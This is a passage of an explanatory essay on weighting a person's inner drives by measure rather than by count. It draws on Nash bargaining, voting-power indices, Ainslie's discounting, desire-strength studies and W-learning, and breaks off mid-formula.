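# Weighting a person's inner drives by measure rather than by count

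## Why counting inner drives gives arbitrary answers

A multi-drive model represents a person as several inner drives, each with its own preferences, and describes how those preferences combine into a single choice. Psychologists, economists and philosophers use versions of it, and they call the parts subagents, selves, motivations or voters. Kaj Sotala, who writes about the mind as a collection of subagents, starts from the ordinary remark that "one part of me wants X, but another part of me wants Y instead". He adds that a part may be fairly passive, such as a set of beliefs that the same system consults only at some times. The model still applies to such a part, because it only requires a drive to rank outcomes.

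The drives for rest and achievement can conflict. In a passage of *The Society of Mind* that Sotala quotes in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Marvin Minsky describes fighting off sleep while he worked on a problem. He imagined a rival about to solve it, got angry and kept going. In his account, his agency for Work exploited Anger to stop Sleep. Work could not turn Sleep off directly, and he thinks this is just as well, because people who could do that would quickly wear their bodies out. If he is right, a sensible verdict gives each drive some of the person's time, though how much is still an open question.

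The simplest approach, weighting by count, gives every drive on the list the same weight. But the verdict then depends on how somebody happened to write the list.

### Utilities, sums and bargains

The tools for combining drives come from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, and the mathematics applies readily to a single person. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) gives the example of choosing dinner when you like good food but your doctor has warned you about blood pressure and blood sugar. Separate rankings for taste, salt and sugar combine into one overall ranking, just as the rankings of a society's members would. Economists use the same approach to explain choices that look irrational. In *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022), a person picks from each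 menu the items that more than a fixed share of imaginary voters endorse, which is pure weighting by count. In *Reason-based choice*, De Clippel and Eliaz replace the vote with a bargain among selves to explain why people tend to choose the intermediate option in a set.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number that expresses how much a drive prefers it. Let t be the share of free time that goes to achievement, from 0 to 1. Achievement has utility t, and rest has utility 1 − t. These numbers represent attitudes to risk as well as the order of preferences, so each drive is indifferent between half the free time for certain and a coin flip for all or nothing. But they have no natural zero or unit. Doubling every number in rest's utility function, or adding 7 to each, gives a function that describes the same preferences. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves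 and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies bargaining theory to a person torn between moral theories, and therefore assumes no privileged zero and no common unit. A normalization is a convention that supplies both. The functions t and 1 − t already use one, which gives each drive 0 at its worst available outcome and 1 at its best.

An aggregation rule combines the drives' preferences, and any weights the drives have, into one choice or ranking.

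The weighted sum multiplies each drive's utility by its weight, adds the results and picks the option with the largest total. The result depends heavily on how the utilities are normalized. If t is the share of time spent working and the weights are equal, the total for achievement and rest is t + (1 − t) = 1, so every division of time scores the same. Doubling rest's utilities changes the total to t + 2(1 − t) = 2 − t, which is largest when no time is spent working, although the drives' preferences haven't changed.

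Weighted Nash bargaining adapts John Nash's theory of how two parties share the gains from a deal. It picks the option that maximizes

$$(u_1 - d_1)^{w_1} \times (u_2 - d_2)^{w_2} \times \cdots \times (u_n - d_n)^{w_n}$$

where u is a drive's utility from the option, w is its weight, and d is its utility at the disagreement point, meaning what the drive gets if the parties strike no bargain. Only options that leave no drive below its disagreement utility are eligible. Without that filter, as *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* points out in explaining the work of the researcher Scott Garrabrant, two losses would multiply into a positive number and could win. Units drop out of this rule. Doubling rest's utilities multiplies every option's score by the same amount, so the winner stays put.

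The bargaining approach gains that robustness but needs a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. This is much less clear for rest and achievement than for two people. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concede that talk of bargaining is metaphorical in such cases and that no obvious fact settles what would happen without agreement. One of their candidates is the "anti-utopia point", which gives each party its worst available utility. For rest and achievement this is zero for both, a combination that no actual division of time produces. They also consider an outside reference such as doing nothing, and the "random dictator" point, where a lottery picks which party gets its favourite option and each party's chance equals its weight.

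The choice of starting point changes how the time is divided. Suppose that without a settlement, 40% of the free time goes to real rest and the remainder to dithering that serves neither drive. Rest then starts from 0.4, so the equal-weight rule maximizes t(0.6 − t), where t is achievement's share of the time, and achievement gets 30%. If both drives started from the anti-utopia point, achievement would get half.

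### One drive, listed twice

With the same anti-utopia point and equal weight on each drive, Nash bargaining maximizes t(1 − t), because a common exponent on both factors doesn't change which t is best. The slope is 1 − 2t, which is zero at t = 1/2, so the person splits the time evenly.

Now somebody describes the same person as having three drives: career, recognition and rest. Career and recognition have identical preferences, both with utility t. The product becomes t × t × (1 − t), or t²(1 − t), whose slope is 2t − 3t², so the maximum moves to t = 2/3 even though nothing about the person has changed. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* gives the example of a company where some shareholders hold several votes. The Nash product can contain one factor per vote, so repeating a party's factor gives that party another vote.

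The other rules are no better. Splitting rest into sleep and leisure instead, again with identical preferences, favours rest by just as much.

| Rule, with equal weight for every listed drive | Achievement, rest | Career, recognition, rest | Achievement, sleep, leisure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote between all work and all rest | Tie | All work | All rest |
| Unweighted sum of utilities | Any t is as good as any other | t = 1 | t = 0 |
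| Equal-count Nash bargaining | t = 1/2 | t = 2/3 | t = 1/3 |

In general, k copies of achievement and m copies of rest give a Nash answer of t = k/(k + m), so changing the number of copies can produce any fraction strictly between 0 and 1. The sum is worse in one respect, since a single extra copy moves it from indifference to an extreme. Changing the disagreement point to the random dictator doesn't help either, because that point also depends on the count. If each of the three listed drives has an equal chance in the lottery, career or recognition is chosen two times in three, so the expected utilities are 2/3 for achievement and 1/3 for rest. The only division that gives both at least that much is t = 2/3.

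Counting has a respectable defence when the voters are people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes Kenneth May's 1952 proof that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every possible pattern of votes, treats the options alike, responds positively to changes in votes and satisfies anonymity. Anonymity means that shuffling the votes among the voters does not change the decision, so unequal voting weights violate it.

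But anonymity assumes that the list of voters is already given. Two citizens are two people however an official describes them, whereas "career" and "recognition" may count as one drive or two depending on the description. The standard definition of an aggregation rule doesn't settle the count, because it takes the set of individuals as fixed. According to the Encyclopedia, majority rule for two voters and majority rule for three are different mathematical objects. May's conditions therefore don't constrain how the results of these two rules should relate when the third voter is a second description of the first.

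Experiments in decision analysis suggest that people might list one drive twice, or at least that a milder version of this mistake is common. In that field, people assign weights to the attributes of a decision (cost, safety, comfort), often arranged in a branching "value tree". Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, examined how the weights change when an objective is presented in more detail. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, report that earlier experiments suggest an attribute gets more weight if the analyst splits it into subattributes. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, build a model on the conjecture that people start by dividing weight equally within each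 branch and then adjust too little.

Under that conjecture, someone who cares equally about rest and achievement but sees career, recognition and rest on one list starts by giving achievement (career and recognition) 2/3 of the weight. If the person corrects half of the error, achievement still gets 7/12. So even when people are free to set their own weights, the number of drives listed may still influence them. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen caution that averages over large groups tend toward even weights and do not describe how any individual behaves. The experiments also concern attributes of external decisions, so they bear on drives only by analogy.

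### A fixed total of weight

The proposed solution is weighting by measure, which replaces equal weights by giving each drive a share of a fixed total, conventionally 1. When someone divides a drive on the list, its parts split that drive's share. For example, suppose achievement and rest each hold 1/2. If achievement is divided into career and recognition, those two together hold 1/2, perhaps 1/4 each, and rest still holds 1/2.

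An aggregation procedure is split-invariant if its outcome stays the same whenever a drive splits and the parts share its weight. Dividing the weight doesn't guarantee this, because some rules treat two drives of weight 0.25 differently from one drive of weight 0.5. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a rule for moral uncertainty, "my favourite theory", which follows whichever theory the person finds most probable. The analogous rule for drives would follow the drive with the largest weight. If achievement has weight 0.6 and rest has 0.4, achievement prevails, but if achievement splits into two parts of 0.3, rest prevails. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that the weighted Nash rule avoids this problem when the parts are exact copies.

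There are two ways to split a drive. A clone split replaces it with several drives that have exactly the same preferences, as when career and recognition both have utility t. A component split replaces it with several drives that have different preferences and together make up the original.

Whether a split produces clones or parts that differ can depend on the options being considered. Career and recognition may well agree completely on how many hours to work, but disagree on whether to take a well-paid job that nobody will ever hear about or a badly paid one in public view. Most divisions people make when describing themselves probably produce parts that can differ in this way, so a fix that handled only clones would leave much of the problem unsolved. When the parts differ, the effect on the outcome depends on the rule and on what "together make up the original" means.

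Weighting by measure also needs starting weights, which no choice of rule can supply. If achievement got its 1/2 because the first list had two drives, then measure has only fixed one arbitrary count and protected it from later revision. If the first list had been career, recognition and rest, the same procedure would have fixed achievement's share, career and recognition combined, at 2/3.

### The missing natural grain

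Someone who favors counting could try to defend it by finding the one correct list of drives. If drives came in natural units, as citizens do, counting them would be no more arbitrary than counting votes.

Formal work gives little reason to expect a single correct count of an agent's parts. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, where a high probability expresses a strong preference. It combines agents by logarithmic pooling, which raises each distribution to the power of its weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales the product so that the probabilities add up to 1. One of its theorems shows that any agent that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of parts from two upward, with any weights that add up to 1, provided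 at least two are positive. The parts pool back to exactly that agent, and each part differs from the whole and from every other part.

In this model, the logarithms of the probabilities act as utilities, and pooling averages them. For example, the achievement drive can be split into two parts, one with its utilities plus a fondness for working outdoors and the other with its utilities minus the same fondness. Pooling the parts at equal weights cancels the fondness and recovers the original drive. Any other preference would work as well, and each part can be split again in the same way, so the division has no privileged stopping point.

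That theorem is about what is mathematically possible and doesn't establish that the parts are psychologically real. Lee and colleagues say their results do not require the components to be interpretable by humans or identifiable inside an actual system. Choice behaviour alone seems unable to show which parts are real. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show that even a researcher who knows exactly how the selves' preferences combine typically gets no testable predictions without a limit on the number of selves, because with enough selves the model can fit whatever the person does. They conclude that reliable information about the number has to be collected, which means the count must come from some source other than the choices.

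Neuroscience is the more promising place to look for units. Sotala describes a model by Peter Redgrave and others in which separate brain systems, such as one for hunger and one for threat, send competing "bids" to the basal ganglia, a region involved in selecting actions. These systems may be the natural units, but a correct list of them would still leave open how much each one counts. In Sotala's account, bids carry different weights depending on how important each system's concern is in the situation, and a strong threat response can override a meal in progress. Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue in *When Counting Conscious Subjects* that, on many naturalistic views of consciousness, even conscious subjects need not come in determinate whole numbers. Drives have vaguer boundaries than subjects do, so a whole-number count of them seems hard to achieve.

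### Where the weight might come from

If counting drives can't determine their weights, something else about the person must. One candidate is influence on behaviour, meaning how much a drive shapes what the person does. Another is motivational strength, or how hard a drive pushes, which can be great even if habit or circumstance usually keeps the drive from affecting behaviour. The third is credence, the probability the person assigns to a drive being right about what is worth pursuing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt weight moral theories by credence, and they describe the difficulty as a conflict "between internal parts of the agent".

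Influence, strength and credence can give different weights to the same person's drives. Suppose someone works every evening out of habit, longs to stop, and on reflection thinks the longing is about half right. Their drive for achievement has a large weight by influence, a smaller one by strength, and one near 1/2 by credence.

Some would reject all of these measures. A smoker who is trying to quit can grant that the craving is powerful and has governed years of behaviour, and still deny that it should count at all in the next decision. On this view, measuring a drive never settles how much weight it ought to have, even if the measurement is accurate and the measures of the drive's parts add up to the measure of the whole.

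## The view that weight should follow influence on behavior

A smoker who gives the craving no weight is relying on a judgement about which drives deserve weight. Weighting by influence is meant to avoid that judgement. Each drive is weighted by how much it already affects the person's behavior, so nobody has to decide whether rest is worthier than achievement. Ranking drives by merit would require someone to judge them, and within one person the obvious candidates are the drives themselves.

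Weighting drives by their influence on behavior also gives results close to the life the person already leads. Suppose achievement takes up 60% of someone's free time and rest takes up the other 40%, so their weights are 0.6 and 0.4. If t is the share of time given to achievement, the weighted Nash rule, applied from the anti-utopia point, maximizes t^0.6 × (1 − t)^0.4. The maximum is at t = 0.6, which is the current division. Anyone unhappy with that division will see this as a fault. The calculation is more useful when the person wastes time on things that serve neither drive, such as evenings of dithering, because the weights then determine how to divide the recovered time.

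### Plans that a drive can break

The best argument for weighting drives by influence is that a plan that ignores a powerful drive will fail. The psychiatrist George Ainslie has given the most detailed explanation of why, starting from how people discount delayed rewards. Under exponential discounting, a reward loses a constant proportion of its remaining value with each day of delay, so the ratio between the values of two rewards stays the same as they approach, and the preference between them never reverses. But *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (Ainslie, 2003) reports that a hyperbola, with value inversely proportional to delay, has repeatedly fit the results of experiments on animals and people better.

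For example, suppose a reward's value is its size divided by one plus the delay in days. An evening off gives a reward of 3 when it begins, and working that evening brings a reward of 6 two days later. Three days before that evening, the time off is worth 3/4 and the work is worth 6/6, or 1, so the person plans to work. When the evening comes, the time off is worth 3 and the work is worth 6/3, or 2, so the person takes the evening off.

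If the person instead chooses for seven consecutive evenings at once, then on the first evening the seven evenings off are worth about 7.8 in total and the seven evenings of work about 8.0, so the person chooses work. Ainslie thinks willpower works this way. People come to treat tonight's choice as a sign of how they will choose on later nights, so each lapse puts the whole series at stake. *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, by Ainslie and Monterosso, describes the result as limited warfare among interests within one individual. In *Sophisticated Bargaining among Internal Interests*, Ainslie (2012) calls the will "a bargaining situation, not an organ" and likens it to the restraint that kept nations from using poison gas in the Second World War.

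A margin of 8.0 to 7.8 is thin. If the wish for rest will be the stronger drive at the start of every evening, a plan that leaves no time for rest is likely to fail, and one that sets aside a few evenings for it has a better chance. The proposal is therefore to weight each drive by how much it can affect the plan.

I think this argument supports less than its defenders need. Ainslie concludes that a currently dominant option must include a way to forestall the options likely to dominate later. Making a concession to a drive is one way to do this, but so is handing your savings to a money manager or taking a drug that spoils the appetite. If a person can easily block a drive, stability gives no reason to make concessions to it.

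Bargaining theory also already accounts for a drive's power to disrupt in the disagreement point rather than in the weight. The drive's utility at that point is what it can get by wrecking the plan. In the earlier example, rest secured 40% of the time without any settlement, and equal weights then left achievement with 30%. Raising rest's weight to 0.6 because it can hold out would count the same threat twice and cut achievement's share to 24%.

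### Committees with vetoes

In the extreme case, a single drive can block any change. John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, once argued that a system can be impossible to exploit and still lack a complete ranking of its options. He argued that such a system amounts to a committee in which any member can veto a change of course.

If every drive has a veto, splitting achievement into career and recognition makes no difference, because both would block the same changes that achievement alone would. But a system of vetoes rarely allows any change. Every shift in the division of free time hurts either achievement or rest, so the person keeps whatever division they already have.

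Wentworth has since changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with a co-author, argues that committee members with vetoes gain by contracting not to use some of them. Its example is two friends who share a pizza and receive a few random offers to change the topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but the first likes anchovy most and the second likes it least. The first therefore vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni, and the second vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy. Suppose each agrees to give up that veto with some probability, chosen so that they get anchovy as often as before. They then get mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, which suits them both. Contracts of this kind push the committee towards a single complete ranking.

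The essay lists several weaknesses in the argument. For example, the members may disagree about which offers to expect, and the argument assumes that they look ahead when they sign but not when they trade. Inner drives add an enforcement problem, since nothing outside the person can hold the drive for rest to an earlier agreement. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't settle how much each member concedes. The essay treats that as a bargaining problem, so vetoes don't determine the weights either.

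### Four meanings of "influence"

A drive's influence depends on how we measure it. Fear of flying may occupy someone for a few minutes a year and still prevent every holiday abroad. The fear has almost no influence if we measure its share of the person's time or choices, but a great deal if we measure what would change if it disappeared. "Influence" can also mean a drive's chance of being decisive, or its coefficient in a fitted model, which is the number that multiplies the drive's utility in the formula that best predicts the person's choices.

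Weighting by measure needs a quantity that still adds up when a drive splits.

Weighting drives by time spent gives the same total when one drive is split into two, provided each hour is counted only once. If a person spends six hours on achievement and logs four under career and two under recognition, the sum is still six. But if career and recognition are duplicates of the same drive, every hour serves both, and the person could accurately log six hours under each. Counting each hour only once restores the total, although nothing in the person's behaviour shows how to divide the hour between the two.

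Coefficients do better. If the fitted model is a weighted sum in which achievement has coefficient 0.6, then any two coefficients for career and recognition that add up to 0.6 give every option the same score as before. The data fix the total and say nothing about the division, which for clones does no harm. The trouble with coefficients is that they depend on the normalization, since doubling every number in a drive's utility function halves its coefficient. (Whether choices can reveal them at all is a separate problem.)

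Measuring a drive's influence by removing it can give a total that is too high or too low when the drive is described as two. Suppose a person goes to the gym because a wish for health, with weight 2, outweighs laziness, with weight 1.5. Without the wish, the person stays home. If we instead describe it as a wish for fitness and a wish to look good, each with weight 1, removing either one keeps the person home. Each half then has the whole drive's effect, so the total doubles. If laziness weighs only 0.5, removing either half changes nothing, so the total is zero.

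This is awkward for the view because the argument about broken plans concerns a drive's power to stop a plan, which is measured by removal or decisiveness. The measures that add up are time shares and coefficients, and the fear of flying shows that a drive's time share can greatly understate its power to derail a plan.

### Weight and power in a vote

Voting theorists have studied the chance of being decisive for decades and have found that it doesn't track weight. In *Influence in Systems with Convex Decisions*, Kurz gives an example with four agents of weights 5, 4, 3 and 1 who decide by weighted median. The agents could be four drives, each favoring some number of hours of work on Saturday. When those numbers are sorted from lowest to highest, the weighted median is the one at which the running total of the weights first reaches 7, just over half of 13. That number becomes the decision.

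Any two of the three heavier drives have at least 7 between them, so the lightest drive can never change the result. The winner is therefore always the middle one of the three heavier drives' proposals. If all orders of the proposals are equally likely, each of the heavier drives has an influence of 1/3, and the lightest has an influence of 0 even though it holds 1/13 of the weight. Kurz concludes that "weights can be different from influence".

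The Shapley-Shubik index is a standard measure of this kind of power. It applies to votes in which a proposal passes if its supporters' total weight reaches a quota. Line up the n voters in some order and let them join the supporters one at a time. The pivotal voter is the one whose arrival brings the total up to the quota. A voter's index is the fraction of all n! orders in which that voter is pivotal, or

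$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where N is the set of voters and v(S) is 1 if the group S can pass a proposal and 0 if it can't. The indices of all voters sum to 1.

If achievement has weight 2, rest and company have weight 1 each, and a plan needs a total weight of 3 to pass, achievement is pivotal whenever it comes second or third. This happens in 4 of the 6 orders, so its power is 2/3. If achievement is instead listed as career and recognition, with weight 1 each, all four drives have equal weight, so each has power 1/4. Career and recognition together have power 1/2. Achievement's share of the total weight is 1/2 under both descriptions, but its power is a quarter lower under the second.

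Splitting a drive can also raise its total power. If three drives must all agree, each has power 1/3. When one splits in two, four must agree, so each has 1/4 and the two halves together have 1/2. Yet the same plans pass as before, because the two halves always agree with each other.

*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) studies this effect as a form of cheating, in which a voter enters under two names to collect a larger payoff. Three of its examples start with the same voters, each of weight 2, and split one into two voters of weight 1, so the examples differ only in the quota. The table includes the Banzhaf index, which is the number of coalitions a voter can tip from losing to winning, rescaled so that all voters' values sum to 1.

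| Quota | Power before the split | Halves together, Shapley-Shubik | Halves together, Banzhaf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Splitting a voter can even move the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices in opposite directions. With one voter of weight 2, four of weight 1 and a quota of 5, splitting the heavy voter into two voters of weight 1 lowers its total Shapley-Shubik power from 2/5 to 1/3 and raises its total Banzhaf power from 5/17 to 1/3.

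Aziz and colleagues also prove general limits on how much splitting a voter in two can change its power. With n voters before the split, the halves' combined Shapley-Shubik power is between 2/(n + 1) and 2n/(n + 1) times the original. With three voters, the gain or loss is therefore at most one half, and the rows for quotas 6 and 5 reach both limits. For the Banzhaf index, the halves' combined power is between 1/n and 2 times the original. The possible loss grows with the number of voters, so the distortion could be larger for a person with a long list of drives than for someone with three.

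The power gained by splitting into more than two parts is harder to bound. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) considers several big voters who may each split into many identities. Their total Shapley-Shubik power is never more than double their share of the votes, however they split, but the Banzhaf index has no such finite bound. In the model, each small voter has one indivisible vote and big voters can't split their holdings into anything smaller, whereas drives have no smallest unit. Where three drives must all agree, one that splits into k parts has k/(k + 2) of the power, so a drive with a third of the weight would have 5/6 of the power if it split into ten.

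Without rescaling, the Banzhaf measure comes close to being additive. It is then the probability that a voter can tip the result when every coalition of the other voters is equally likely. In proving their bound, Aziz and colleagues show that when a voter is split in two, the halves together can tip exactly twice as many coalitions as the whole could. The number of possible coalitions also doubles, so the halves' probabilities add up to the original probability. This result doesn't extend to splits into more parts. In a group of three drives that must be unanimous, each drive has a probability of 1/4. If one drive is split in two, its parts still total 1/4, but if it is split in three, they total only 3/16.

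### Copies that add nothing

Drives can also push towards the same end, in which case we need to measure how much each contributes. The Shapley value, of which the Shapley-Shubik index is a special case, is the average amount a contributor adds when it joins the group, taken over every possible order of joining. In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) examine what happens to this value when a contributor appears several times under different names. They assume that a contributor adds less to a larger group (diminishing returns) and that a copy adds nothing once another copy is present.

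Their numerical example also applies to a student who studies out of ambition, curiosity and fear of failing. Ambition alone produces 3 hours of study. It adds 2 hours if one of the other motives is already at work, and 1 hour if both are. Its Shapley value is the average, 2 hours. If someone instead lists ambition as two motives, career and recognition, either of which would produce the same hours without the other, their combined Shapley value is 7/3 hours. The student studies no longer than before, but curiosity and fear together lose a third of an hour of credit.

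Han and colleagues give formulas that extend the example to any number of copies. "Removal" is the number of hours lost if one listed drive disappears, summed over the copies. The Banzhaf value is a drive's average contribution over all groups of the other drives.

| Times ambition is on the list | Shapley value, total | Banzhaf value, total | Removal, total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
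| 2 | 7/3 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 5/2 | 3/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 13/5 | 1 | 0 |

As the number of copies grows, the Shapley total rises towards 3, the amount ambition produces alone, because copies come early in more of the orders and add the most when they do. The Banzhaf total falls towards zero.

Han and colleagues call the Banzhaf value and the removal measure "replication robust" because a contributor can't profit from copying itself. That is the right standard for a market in which sellers might pass off duplicates as new goods. Weighting drives also requires that a drive not lose weight when it is described in several ways. If describing ambition in four ways halves its weight, the outcome still depends on the description.

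### Measuring the whole drive first

A defender of influence weights can reply that we should measure the influence of the whole drive and then divide it between the halves, without recomputing the index with the halves as separate voters. Achievement has power 2/3 in the vote with quota 3, so its halves, career and recognition, get 1/3 each, or any other two numbers that add up to 2/3.

The index changes when achievement is split into career and recognition because it counts orders in which another drive joins the supporters after career but before recognition. If the two halves are clones, with identical preferences, they would always join together, so the usual index's assumption that they are independent is false. When only the orders in which they are adjacent are counted, one of them is pivotal exactly when achievement would have been, which restores the 2/3.

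But the reply requires knowing which entries on the list belong together. With clones, the person's past choices might show this, since career and recognition would never have favored different options. Yet the two might diverge next month, if somebody offers a well-paid job in obscurity, and past choices can't rule that out.

The defender must also decide how to group the other drives. Achievement has power 2/3 only because rest and company are listed as two voters with weight 1 each. If they were listed as one drive, "leisure", with weight 2, achievement and leisure would both have to agree to reach the quota of 3, and achievement's power would be 1/2. Measuring achievement as a whole doesn't prevent this, because only the other drives were regrouped. To get a definite number, the defender must already know the correct way to divide the whole person into drives, and anyone who knew that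 could have counted the drives instead.

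## The view that weight should follow motivational strength

Regrouping the drives for rest and company changed the achievement drive's power in the vote because a drive's influence depends on all the other drives. Weighting drives by motivational strength seems to avoid this problem. How strongly a drive motivates someone appears to be a fact about that drive, and it shouldn't change when the other drives are described differently.

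In *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, the philosopher Federico Burdman points out that a powerful desire may never lead to action, because a more powerful one always outweighs it. He also discusses a case from Alfred Mele in which lightning leaves a man permanently unable to attempt anything. There would still be a fact about which of his desires was stronger at that moment, although none of them will influence his behavior again. Even a weak desire, such as a mild liking for the scenic route, can determine which way someone walks home for years if no other desire competes with it.

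Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012), in *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, collected 7,827 reports of everyday desires from 205 adults over a week. Desires for sleep had an average strength of 4.54 on the study's scale, compared with 4.03 for desires to eat. Yet people who tried to resist sleep gave in 15% of the time, compared with 22% for eating. They also tried to resist sleep more often, on 61% of occasions compared with 44%. Opportunity probably explains part of the gap, since it is easier to eat at a desk than to nap there.

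The case for weighting by strength is that a suppressed drive still counts. Suppose someone habitually spends 90% of their free time on achievement, though their longing for rest is just as strong as their wish to achieve. The weighted Nash rule would keep this division if the weights followed influence, but would recommend an even split if they followed strength, at 1/2 each. If a drive's strength also reflects how much it stands to gain or lose, the even split takes those stakes into account, while the person's current use of time does not.

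All of this needs a way to measure strength, and the available measures disagree.

### How strong a drive feels

Burdman gives several reasons to distrust the obvious measure, the intensity of the feeling. A psychiatrist may feel intensely attracted to a patient but want more strongly to do right and keep her career. Burdman says that seeing his daughter again is among the things he wants most, but he barely feels the desire while he writes because he is confident that he will see her. If he came to doubt it, he would feel desperate. On his account, his belief would have changed, while the desire would be as strong as before.

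Expectation also affects cravings. Burdman cites an experiment in which smokers reported more craving when the experimenters led them to believe they could smoke soon. If felt intensity set the weights, the wish to smoke would count for more whenever the smoker expected to smoke soon.

Addiction raises a different difficulty, because Hofmann and colleagues found that desires for tobacco and alcohol had the lowest average strength of all the desires they studied. Either these desires are weaker than people think or the ratings miss something. Burdman suspects the ratings are at fault, partly because craving questionnaires often let people decide what "strong" means. A craving that someone could resist on any one occasion is also much harder to resist forty times a day. Burdman argues that an addictive desire's strength lies partly in how often it returns and partly in how long it lasts despite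 reasons to give it up.

*On Strength of Desires* (2026), a conference abstract, proposes measuring a desire's strength by its power over attention rather than over action. It argues that a strong desire can have no power over action, because a belief or repression blocks it or the person lacks the means. Burdman's example of a teenage guitarist fits this view well. She thinks about buying an electric guitar several times a day, compares models, imagines her friends' reactions and finds it hard to return to other things. Her attention shows that the desire is strong even in a week when she does nothing about it.

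Burdman concludes that strength has several dimensions and that none is privileged in itself, though one may be more useful for a given purpose. That is a reasonable account of the ordinary word, but it is less helpful for assigning weights, which requires a single number for each drive. Baker identifies a related problem in *The Verdictive Organization of Desire*. Motivational force and felt intensity both seem relevant to which desire is strongest, but defining strength in terms of them leaves what a person wants considerably indeterminate.

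### What an animal or person will pay

Experimenters who study animals can't ask for ratings, so they measure what the animal will do for a reward. In a progressive-ratio schedule, a rat might have to press a lever once for the first pellet, twice for the second, four times for the third, and so on. The breakpoint is the last requirement it completes before giving up. A demand curve plots how much an animal or person consumes as each unit of the reward takes more work or money to get. When the drive is strong, consumption falls little as the requirement rises.

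These measures don't rely on anyone's description of a feeling. But a breakpoint also depends on how much the animal dislikes pressing the lever. Two equally hungry rats will stop at different points if one is tired, so the breakpoint reflects hunger relative to the drive for rest. Willingness to pay has the same defect, because a rich person will pay more than a poor one for a meal that both want equally.

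How much someone would give up for something also shows only how much they want it overall, and several drives may lead them to want it. If someone would give up ten evenings for a promotion, that figure combines their drives for career and recognition, and we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

How strongly a person wants something can also differ from how much they enjoy it. Kent Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he and his colleagues believed until the late 1980s that wanting a reward and liking it necessarily went together. The dominant theory then was that the brain chemical dopamine produces the pleasure of food, sex and drugs, according to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, which he wrote with Terry Robinson.

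To test that theory, researchers needed a sign of pleasure that didn't depend on the animal's willingness to work. Berridge's group used facial reactions to taste. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* explains that sweetness produces characteristic mouth and face movements even in rats without a working forebrain and in infants born without one. Experimenters can therefore put something sweet in an animal's mouth and count the positive reactions without requiring the animal to seek the food.

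In one set of animal experiments, a toxin called 6-OHDA removed up to 99% of the dopamine from the striatum and the nucleus accumbens, regions involved in reward. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obesity* reports that the animals' positive reactions to sweetness did not decrease. If dopamine produced the pleasure, those reactions should have largely disappeared.

*Reconceptualizing anhedonia* describes other experiments in which raising dopamine made rats run more eagerly towards sweet rewards and work harder for food, although manipulating dopamine did not reliably change "liking". Increasing the number of one type of dopamine receptor made animals less willing to work for a reward but left "liking" intact. By contrast, morphine injected into the nucleus accumbens increased the number of positive facial reactions, a sign of pleasure.

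The results in people are similar. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, drugs that block dopamine receptors, or diets that reduce dopamine release, lowered people's reported desire for more of a food or drug without lowering their ratings of its pleasure.

A drive's weight can depend on whether its strength is measured by effort or by pleasure. Suppose that on either measure, the drive for sweets has strength 1 and all the other drives together have strength 2, so sweets get 1/3 of the weight. If a change in dopamine then doubles the effort the person will make for sweets without changing the pleasure they get from them, the drive's weight rises to 1/2 under the effort measure but stays at 1/3 under the pleasure measure.

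It is less clear how often this matters. According to the same review, wanting normally follows a reward's value, and many of the exceptions involve interference with the dopamine system, including by addictive drugs. If so, measuring by effort and measuring by pleasure may give roughly similar weights for most ordinary drives. Cravings would be the main exception, and they are also the drives whose weight people are most likely to dispute.

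"Wanting" in quotation marks need not involve a conscious goal, according to an explanation quoted in *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder*. Someone may therefore work hard for a thing without wanting it in the everyday sense, and an effort measure would still count the drive as strong.

### The loss when another drive wins

A different approach measures how much worse a drive does when the person follows another drive. In *W-learning*, the computer scientist Mark Humphrys turned this into a procedure for robots with several goals. Each goal belongs to a separate "agent", which corresponds to a drive and has its own rewards. The procedure has four steps, which the robot repeats at every moment.

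1. The robot observes its situation, or state, x. Each drive i has a Q-value, Q_i(x, a), for every action a. This estimates the total reward the drive will receive if the robot takes that action and then does what is best for the drive, with later rewards discounted. The drive proposes the action a_i with its highest Q-value.
2. Each proposal comes with a number, W_i(x), and the robot carries out the proposal with the highest one. The drive behind it is the leader in that state.
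3. The robot arrives in a new state, y, and each drive receives its own reward, r_i. All the drives use the result to improve their Q-values.
4. Every drive except the leader updates its W-value:

$$W_i(x) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,W_i(x) + \alpha\Bigl[Q_i(x,a_i) - \bigl(r_i + \gamma \max_b Q_i(y,b)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

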